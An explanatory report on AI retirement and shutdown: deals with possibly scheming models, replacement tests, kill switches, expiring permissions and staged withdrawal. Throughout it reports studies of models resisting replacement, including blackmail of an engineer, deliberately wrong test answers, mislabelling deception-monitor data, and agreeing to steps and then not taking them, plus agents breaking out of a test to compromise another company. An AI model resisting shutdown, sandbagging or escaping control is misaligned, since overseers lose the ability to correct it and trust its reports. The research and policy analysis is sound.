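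They argue that a deal with the first model could have prevented this. The developer would donate money to a foundation representing the model's interests. In return, the model would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage, and report any security flaws it had found. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools to check whether the model had kept its side of the deal. People also have an advantage over the successor as trading partners, because they already exist and can negotiate.

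Whether such a deal is possible depends on trust. Let b be the share of its aims that the model expects to achieve without a deal, x the share that the payment would achieve, and c its confidence that people will pay. It gains by accepting if

c × x > b

Suppose b is 1% and c is 20%. The model then needs an offer worth more than 5% of the future. If its help would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by five percentage points, people should offer at most about 5% for it, so no deal benefits both sides. If c is 50%, any offer between 2% and 5% benefits both sides. Models with modest aims would accept smaller offers.

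#### Obstacles to a deal

Trust is hard to build because developers routinely deceive models in tests. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick models into revealing misalignment. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies attach a credible "honest" label to genuine offers and compensate models they deceive in safety tests. But a company that couldn't deceive models at all would lose many of its current testing methods.

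A model can't own property or sue for payment, but a foundation could hold money for it. Immediate payments would require less trust from the model than promises about the distant future. People can quickly check some kinds of help from the model, such as evidence of past sabotage, but not a promise never to attempt a takeover.

It is also uncertain who the agreement would bind. One copy of a model might accept an offer in one conversation while the other copies had no information about it. Stastny and colleagues suggest training the model on documents about the deal, but it is not known whether this would make its behaviour consistent.

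Timing also limits the opportunity for a deal. A developer has little reason to offer one to a model it can already control, and a model with a good chance of taking over has little reason to accept. If AI improves very quickly, there may be hardly any time between these two stages.

Even an honest deal could have bad effects. Transformer points out that a reward for evidence of past scheming might encourage a model to scheme and save the evidence. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in the article, adds that a model that confesses gives its developer a reason to retrain it or keep it out of use, so the deal may be bad for the model.

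#### A small deal that researchers carried out

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested whether an offer could stop Claude 3 Opus from misleading experimenters about tasks it objected to. The model could state its objection, and in one version it could also direct up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. It accepted the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But the money had no more effect than a chance to raise its objections with Fish.

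This shows that giving a model an honest alternative can change its behavior. It is weaker evidence about a scheming model that wants power, because that model would lose much more by revealing its aims.

### Tests in which models face replacement

#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described the best-known test in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that a new AI system would soon replace it, and the emails also contained compromising information about the engineer in charge of the replacement. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

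The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of trials even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, and it did so more often when they implied that the values differed. The theory about successors predicts that difference, but it doesn't predict the high rate with shared values, because a model that cared only about its aims would have welcomed a better successor with the same aims.

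Anthropic says the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with decision-makers by email, but the scenario was deliberately designed so that only blackmail could improve its chances of survival. The 84% is therefore the rate at which the model chose blackmail over accepting replacement in this situation, and can't be used to estimate how often deployed models do anything similar.

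A larger study of agentic misalignment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) suggests that artificial scenarios can also hide bad behaviour. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of trials when it described the scenario as genuine, but in only 6.5% when it said it was being tested. These figures don't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random. In the same study, instructions against blackmail reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

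#### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked each model to decide on the same software upgrade twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The replacement always had slightly better average test scores. The researchers counted how often a model kept the old system when playing that role but chose the replacement when the roles were switched.

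Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it only 3.5% of the time. But in a later test with real benchmark results, it also agreed to be replaced by some models with lower reported scores than its own. Its consistency may therefore partly reflect a tendency to accept replacement.

The inconsistency might come from role-playing rather than resistance to replacement. A person asked to represent two companies in turn might also argue for each. But fixed loyalty to a role doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, since more reasoning generally reduced it. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 70% at low reasoning effort to 38% at high effort.

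In the test with real results, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. This gap may mean that the model treats a successor from its own family as a continuation of itself. But it could also reflect what the model had learned about product families, so it doesn't show that the two Gemini models share aims.

#### Agents with tools

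Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models as agents with simulated tools. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person asked the agent to handle a decision about itself, such as shutting down, handing over its work or reporting its own fault. The researchers counted it as self-preservation when the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They used other language models to judge the agents' behaviour and fixed rules to check the record of tool use.

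Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 trials. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the step the person needed didn't happen. Agents often agreed to a step and then didn't take it, so someone reading only the conversation would have missed the problem.

The overall rate depends on what the researchers counted and how they built the scenarios. For example, in 43% of its cases, Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which could be reasonable. Most scenarios also combined several pressures, including permanent deletion and little chance of discovery. Comparisons between matched scenarios are more informative because both versions are equally artificial.

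| Behaviour | When more was at stake for the agent | When less was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation that blocked the needed step | 24% (permanent deletion) | 12% (restriction) |
| Deliberate wrong answers on a knowledge test | 24% (a high score meant replacement and deletion) | 5% (the score had no such effect) |
| Mislabelled training data for a deception monitor | 21% (it would monitor the agent) | 7% (it would monitor someone else) |

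When asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, a coding agent showed self-preservation in 10% of trials. The rate rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Some apparent resistance to replacement may therefore reflect concern for the work or for the people who depend on it.

The agents' suspicion that they were being tested doesn't seem to explain the results. Of the three models with saved reasoning, two identified almost every trial as a test and still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were being evaluated only reduced the rate from 68% to 60%.

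### Could promises to keep the weights help?

Anthropic hopes that its promise to preserve models will reduce their resistance to retirement. In theory, the effect depends on a model's goals. If the goal is its own survival, being stored may make retirement seem less final. But storage doesn't advance a goal in the outside world unless someone runs the model again.

The comparison of deletion with restriction gives indirect support. When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with restriction, agents cited their own fate in 3% of trials, down from 10%, but still cited their task in 12%. The change also reduced the rate of blocked steps by 39 percentage points for Haiku 5.5 but barely affected it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

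Restriction is milder than storage, however, because a restricted agent keeps running. The knowledge test combined replacement with deletion of the weights, so its results don't separate the effects of the two. A promise to keep the weights would prevent the deletion but not the replacement.

A developer might also present the successor as a continuation of the old model. Migliarini and colleagues tested this on two versions of Qwen3-30B by describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the system in use. The inconsistency fell from 77% to 68% in the ordinary version and from 33% to 17% in the version trained to reason. The drop in the reasoning version is uncertain because its original score varied by about 15 points between runs.

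A promise about retirement can change a model's incentives only if the model knows about the promise and believes it. Anthropic's promise is public, so future models may learn about it in training. But training could also make newer models calmer about retirement regardless of the promise, so a change in their behaviour wouldn't show that the promise had worked.

If a scheming model believes a promise that it will be run again, it loses less by being retired, just as it would if its successors shared its aims. By the timing rule, this could give it less reason to do something reckless before its retirement date, but also more reason to stay hidden and wait.

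## Can loss of capability or influence be used as a safety measure?

Developers and governments can limit a dangerous model by retiring it or by withdrawing its compute or permissions, as long as it runs on servers they can reach. Distribution shift, ageing and forgetting also weaken models, but nobody can control these processes well enough to rely on them for safety.

### Six tests for a safety measure

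A safety measure is useful only if someone has the means and authority to apply it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of them, nothing halted the system while the harm was under way. Companies, agencies, courts and service providers were responsible for 87% of the stops that did happen, and automatic cut-offs inside the system for the other 13%.

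In some cases a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. These cases usually lacked the legal authority to order a stop, but those involving systems that act on their own over many steps usually lacked the technology. These findings are rough because two language models did the first round of coding, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases. The findings also depend partly on Perez's choice to count harms from deepfakes as gaps in the law.

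The measure also has to work faster than the harm spreads. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A measure that only OpenAI could apply would have come too late.

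Halting an agent completely is harder than halting a chatbot. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and a halt at one can leave the others running. For example, if the developer stops the model from answering, an order that the agent has already placed still goes through. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system is fairly simple if it exists only in data centres, but may be impossible once copies of its weights are in use on many home computers.

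A safety measure should be hard for unauthorized people to reverse. A banned user shouldn't be able to regain access by opening a new account, but the developer should be able to restore a model after fixing it. The measure's side effects, such as broken services, must do less harm than it prevents.

Finally, the measure shouldn't give an AI or its developer a reason to behave worse. An AI that knows the deadline might act before it. A developer that would have to withdraw a model after finding a flaw has less reason to look for one. Perez found that most laws leave the developer or its customers to judge whether the threshold for a stop has been crossed.

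### How each force performs

"Yes" in this table means that a force passes the test.

| Force | Someone can apply it | Fast | Reaches all copies | Hard to reverse | Tolerable side effects | No perverse incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ageing of agents | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forgetting under updates | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
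| Displacement by newer models | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Retirement | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Withdrawal of compute or permission | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Distribution shift affects every copy of a model, including downloaded ones, and has no deadline that an AI could try to beat. But nobody can choose which skills it weakens, and it usually takes months or years. A search tool or further training can undo much of it, and it makes useful work less reliable as well as harmful work.

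Each agent ages separately, over dozens of sessions, and an operator can often reverse the ageing by rebuilding the agent's memory. Ageing doesn't give anyone a reason to misbehave, but no one can control what an agent forgets, so it may forget a user's food allergy and still remember how to do something dangerous.

Developers can try to remove a dangerous skill from a model through further training, called unlearning, but the training may not remove the intended skill. The update takes time to develop and test, and it can replace every hosted copy of the model but not the copies people have downloaded. The training may also weaken other abilities and make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can often restore the skill with a little more training. Developers' incentives are mixed because they only need the model to fail a test for the dangerous skill,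 even if it keeps the skill. A scheming model could also fail the test deliberately.

A developer can start displacement by releasing a better model, but it can't make users switch. Old versions take months to lose most of their share of use, and much longer for translation. Users can return to the old version while it is still in service. The biggest drawback is that displacement works only by bringing a more capable model into use, and it rewards developers for releasing new models quickly.

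A developer can decide alone to retire a model, and retirement covers every copy that the developer hosts. It could take effect immediately, but notice periods usually delay it by two months or more. The developer can also bring the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Retirement breaks programs that depend on the model, and announcing the date in advance gives a misaligned model a reason to act before then.

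Withdrawing compute or permission is the fastest way to reduce a deployed AI system's capability or influence. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Cloud companies and customers can also withdraw the compute or permissions they control. These measures don't reach most downloaded copies, although chip licences could in principle restrict some of them. Customers can move to another supplier, and a broad order hurts harmless users. The threat of an order also gives developers a reason not to disclose flaws.

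### The first frameworks

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early plan for deliberately reducing a deployed system's capability or influence as a safety measure. Because tests before release can't catch every danger, O'Brien and colleagues borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for attacks that get past their defences.

A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer should decide in advance what would trigger each of these measures and who has the authority to act. Automatic triggers suit harms that happen too fast for a person to intervene, such as a model giving out the design of a dangerous virus. People still need the power to act when no trigger fires. That authority can be shared, as in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line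 can pull a cord to halt production.

NIST, the US standards institute, asks organizations in its risk management framework to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and without increasing risk (Govern 1.7). The accompanying guidance, as reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, says an organization may need to deactivate a system when it reaches the end of its life, when its risks exceed what the organization will tolerate, or when nobody can fix a problem in time. The guidance is voluntary, and each organization sets its own level of tolerable risk.

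The Australian Government's standard *Decommission* covers the whole production system as well as the model, because parts left running could allow unauthorized access or a data breach. For an agent, these parts would include stored passwords and tool connections.

Developers' own policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that allows a developer to return to an earlier version of a model or, as a last resort, remove the model from the market. The reviewers found that the policy didn't specify precisely what would trigger either step.

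### Service that ends unless someone renews it

A model normally stays in service until its developer decides to withdraw it. Under expiry by default, a regulator or the developer approves the model for a fixed period, such as six months, and service then ends unless reviewers extend the approval. Before the period ends, reviewers test the model with the tools people currently use and study any incidents. They then renew the approval, narrow it or let it lapse.

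Approvals that expire unless a review renews them suit AI models because a new harness can make an approval out of date even when the weights don't change. The retirement dates developers publish today set a deadline but don't require a review, since a developer can extend a date or let it pass for purely commercial reasons.

The proposals closest to this are the chip licences described earlier. Perez sees a similar structure in the capability checkpoints that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026. With checkpoints, developers would agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they had met certain conditions. However, this would restrict only the development of new models, so old ones could stay in use.

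Letting approvals expire is too slow for emergencies. If a danger is equally likely to appear at any time between reviews, the average wait until the next review is half the approval period, or three months for a six-month approval. Shorter periods reduce the wait but leave less time for each review.

The review also depends on good evidence, and the developer, which knows the model best, usually wants to keep selling it. Anthropic's safety policy, which Perez quotes, warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to obscure the evidence. A misaligned model that expected renewal would have a reason to behave well, but perhaps only until the review was over.

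Perez proposes that emergency stop orders should also expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Each order would include the conditions for restarting the system. The expiry would protect a developer from an official who imposed a ban and then forgot about it.

### Permissions that expire

A company can let an agent's authority lapse while the agent keeps running. For example, an assistant that books a business trip needs permission to spend money only until it has booked the trip. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that has become outdated or excessive as the work has changed.

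A time limit solves only part of this problem, because permission may outlast the task it was for or run out halfway through. The paper's remedies also include limits on the number of uses, and checks at set points or after particular events. An action acceptable as the first step of a task may be unacceptable as the fiftieth, after the agent has passed work to several other agents.

A change in the agent can also invalidate an old permission. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers whether permission should still count after a change to the model, harness or memory, and proposes a fixed ceiling on authority set by the user. The agent's current authority can vary below that ceiling, but nothing the agent does while working can raise the ceiling. If the ceiling allowed only small purchases, a flawless record of making them would not let the agent make large ones unless a person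 allowed it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests matching agents' permissions to the stakes. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo, while permissions in areas such as healthcare would adjust to the level of risk. Software would keep checking permissions and revoke them automatically.

Researchers have paid little attention to taking permissions away. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many ways to grant and check permission but almost none to revoke it as circumstances change or let it expire. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that most of the five commercial products it examined let users edit or revoke what they had allowed, which few research systems did. Manual revocation still depends on the user remembering to do it.

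Frequent renewal can overload reviewers. If a company has 50 agents with 20 permissions each, daily expiry means 1,000 decisions a day, while monthly expiry means about 33 a day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that tired reviewers may approve requests without reading them. Short limits therefore make the most sense for the few permissions that could allow serious damage, such as access to payments or the power to delete records.

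### Reducing access in stages

Problems with a deployed model can often be handled without shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that greatly raises the hourly limit on requests customers can send its model. The change makes long-running agents practical for the first time, and some people use them to destabilize a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

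More recent proposals set out similar series of escalating steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four: slowing down access, suspending a customer, withdrawing a version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. It found that four vendors offered parts of this.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House in July, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. According to Lieu's office, regulators could choose to slow a system, limit access to it, suspend it or order a full shutdown. Companies would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could find out what went wrong. The bill had not become law by October.

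These ladders work only while the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues say most of their measures can't be enforced on models with open weights. Lieu has acknowledged that his bill, as written, wouldn't affect such models, according to his office.

### Emergency withdrawal

A second scenario from 2023 shows how partial limits can fail. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and other people use it to devise prompts that get past the filters on a rival company's stronger model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The stronger model's developer considers limiting access to trusted customers but decides against it because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. The developer instead withdraws the model from everyone, trains its defences against the leaked model, and then restores the service.

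The suspension of Claude Fable 5 followed a similar course. The government said it was concerned about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked it, and access returned in stages. According to Perez, most laws on stopping AI neglect this kind of staged return, which depended on evidence of a fix.

The episode is weaker evidence that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only minor flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, an attacker could have switched to another company's model the same day. The government considered the bypass grave, but Rozenshtein criticizes the order for relying on disputed facts without a clear standard.

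### Keeping a retired model for research

A developer can also retire a model from general use but let selected researchers keep working with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested giving external auditors fuller access to a model than other users have, and a developer could continue to give selected people this access after retirement. One of Olle Häggström's readers proposed a stricter version that uses an offline facility. Anthropic continues to offer Claude Opus 3 under a much looser version.

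Restricting a model to researchers removes nearly all of its users but still lets researchers study what went wrong. It suits a model with an unusual flaw better than one with a dangerous skill, because a thief could get that skill by stealing a single copy. OpenAI has shown that strict conditions are possible for a model in development. Perez reports that in August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, it moved the model to isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools.

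### A flaw in a model that thousands of applications use

Suppose 5,000 applications use a model, and researchers discover a prompt that makes it reveal private data. If the developer did nothing, attackers would use the flaw to cause 100 serious incidents a month for two years, or 2,400 in total. Assume that each application accounts for an equal share of these incidents, and that a replacement model doesn't have the flaw.

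Suppose also that 10% of the applications would switch in time with 60 days' notice and 85% with a year's notice. These figures roughly follow Kim's findings about public software projects, although the one-year figure came from a single OpenAI tool. If applications leave at a steady rate, an average of 5% have left during the 60 days, so there are 2 × 100 × 0.95 = 190 incidents. Over a year, the average is 42.5%, so there are 12 × 100 × 0.575 = 690.

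| Choice (invented numbers) | Incidents still to come | Incidents prevented | Applications that break | Applications that break if a fallback works for 80% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | 0 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 days' notice | 190 | 2,210 | 4,500 | 900 |
| One year's notice | 690 | 1,710 | 750 | 150 |

The best choice depends on how bad an incident is compared with a broken application. Let w be the number of broken applications that would be as bad as one incident. Immediate shutdown then costs 5,000 and a year's notice costs 750 + 690w, so immediate shutdown is better if

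w > 4,250 / 690 ≈ 6.2

Sixty days' notice is never the best of the three options. It beats immediate shutdown only if w is below 2.6, and in that range a year's notice is better still. Few programmers move within 60 days, so the notice saves only a tenth of the applications while giving attackers two more months.

A fallback changes the answer more than the notice period does. If the developer automatically sends requests to a substitute model that works for 80% of applications, the threshold drops from 6.2 to 1.2, so immediate shutdown is the better choice even if an incident is only slightly worse than a broken application. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallbacks in advance and writing them into contracts, at least for services where an interruption could endanger people. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

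Announcing the flaw could also alert attackers to it. If this doubled the number of incidents, the threshold without a fallback would fall to 3.1. A developer might therefore withdraw the model first and explain the details later.

These figures treat every application alike, but a real developer could keep a hospital connected while cutting off a game. The developer might also be able to repair the model. If a repair took three weeks, as it did for Fable 5, a temporary suspension would prevent the same incidents as a permanent shutdown but break the applications for much less time.

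### Objections and replies

#### The replacement is usually stronger

Retiring a model rarely makes the AI systems in use less capable, because most programmers move to the successor the developer recommends. If the danger comes from a skill that grows with each generation, retirement could increase the danger.

The objection is right about routine retirement. It applies less to a withdrawal that returns users to an older model, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest as a response when someone uses a new model to design a pathogen. This works only if the older model is still running, so rapid retirement rules it out. A developer that wants this option should keep the previous version ready until it is confident in the new one. It could also hold the successor to the same safety review before moving users to it.

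#### A cautious developer may lose its users

If only one developer withdraws its best model, it may lose business without making the public safer, because rivals regularly release comparable models. O'Brien and colleagues worried that careful companies would fall behind careless ones, and suggested common standards, regulation and financial incentives.

A supporter of the Kill Switch Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, argues that developers able to shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but a developer that actually shuts down a system still loses revenue. The loss may be modest if a substitute is ready, since few programmers in Kim's study switched AI providers when a model was retired.

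Coordination would help more. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal for shared checkpoints on the day he published it. But the proposal is voluntary, and each company would still gain by being the last to slow down.

#### People come to depend on the model

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few people had time to build on either. A model that hospitals and banks have used for a year is much harder to remove, and users may get no warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that a government order can remove a hosted model at any time, usually leaving customers with no claim under their contracts.

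Dependence on an AI system is partly a design choice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a rule that no deployment may create dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. If such a dependency appears, people should restore the ability to shut down before the AI continues safety-relevant work.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients or authorizing payments. He also suggests a delay before an agent's most damaging actions become final, so that stopping the agent could still cancel a large transfer or recover deleted files. Spare staff and backup systems cost money even when nothing goes wrong, but they protect against ordinary outages, and without them a government might hesitate to stop a dangerous system.

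#### Nobody can aim drift or forgetting

This objection is largely right. A developer can't use drift to remove a model's knowledge of how to make weapons while keeping its knowledge of how to treat patients. Even unlearning, which is designed to be that selective, is often easy to undo.

People can still speed up one useful kind of decline by fixing the software flaws that a model can exploit. This doesn't require access to the model, which makes it valuable for models with open weights. The fixes protect only people who install them, and they don't prevent harms that don't depend on software flaws.

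### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer can also limit a model's influence by never releasing it. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The report, published by Axios in November, relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who describe a debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some people at the companies think the safety problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

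OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Internal use does well on several of the six tests. The company can act quickly, and it controls every copy unless someone has stolen the weights or the model has copied itself outside the company. No outside customers depend on the model, and criminals can't simply buy access. However, the company can easily reverse the decision, and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

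Whether withholding a model from public release reduces its influence depends on what the company does with it. An unreleased model has far fewer users, but each copy may have more computing power and wider permissions than a public version would. If it helps design its successors, it can affect everyone who later uses them. Unreleased models have already had effects outside their companies. An Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and other unreleased models carried out an attack on Hugging Face.

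Secrecy also weakens outside checks. The public can't discover flaws in a model it has never used, and governments may not know how capable the model is. Secrecy also gives the company an advantage, and therefore a reason to keep the model secret even if the safety concern disappears. Independent evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei has proposed, would reduce this problem if they could publish what they found.

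Some people favour a middle course, in which outsiders get products for particular fields, such as science or business, but not the general model. These products are similar to the "narrowed" models that O'Brien and colleagues described in 2023. How much this approach limits influence would depend on the product. A service that only checks mathematical proofs would be hard to misuse, but selling a general coding agent to thousands of businesses would be close to a public release.
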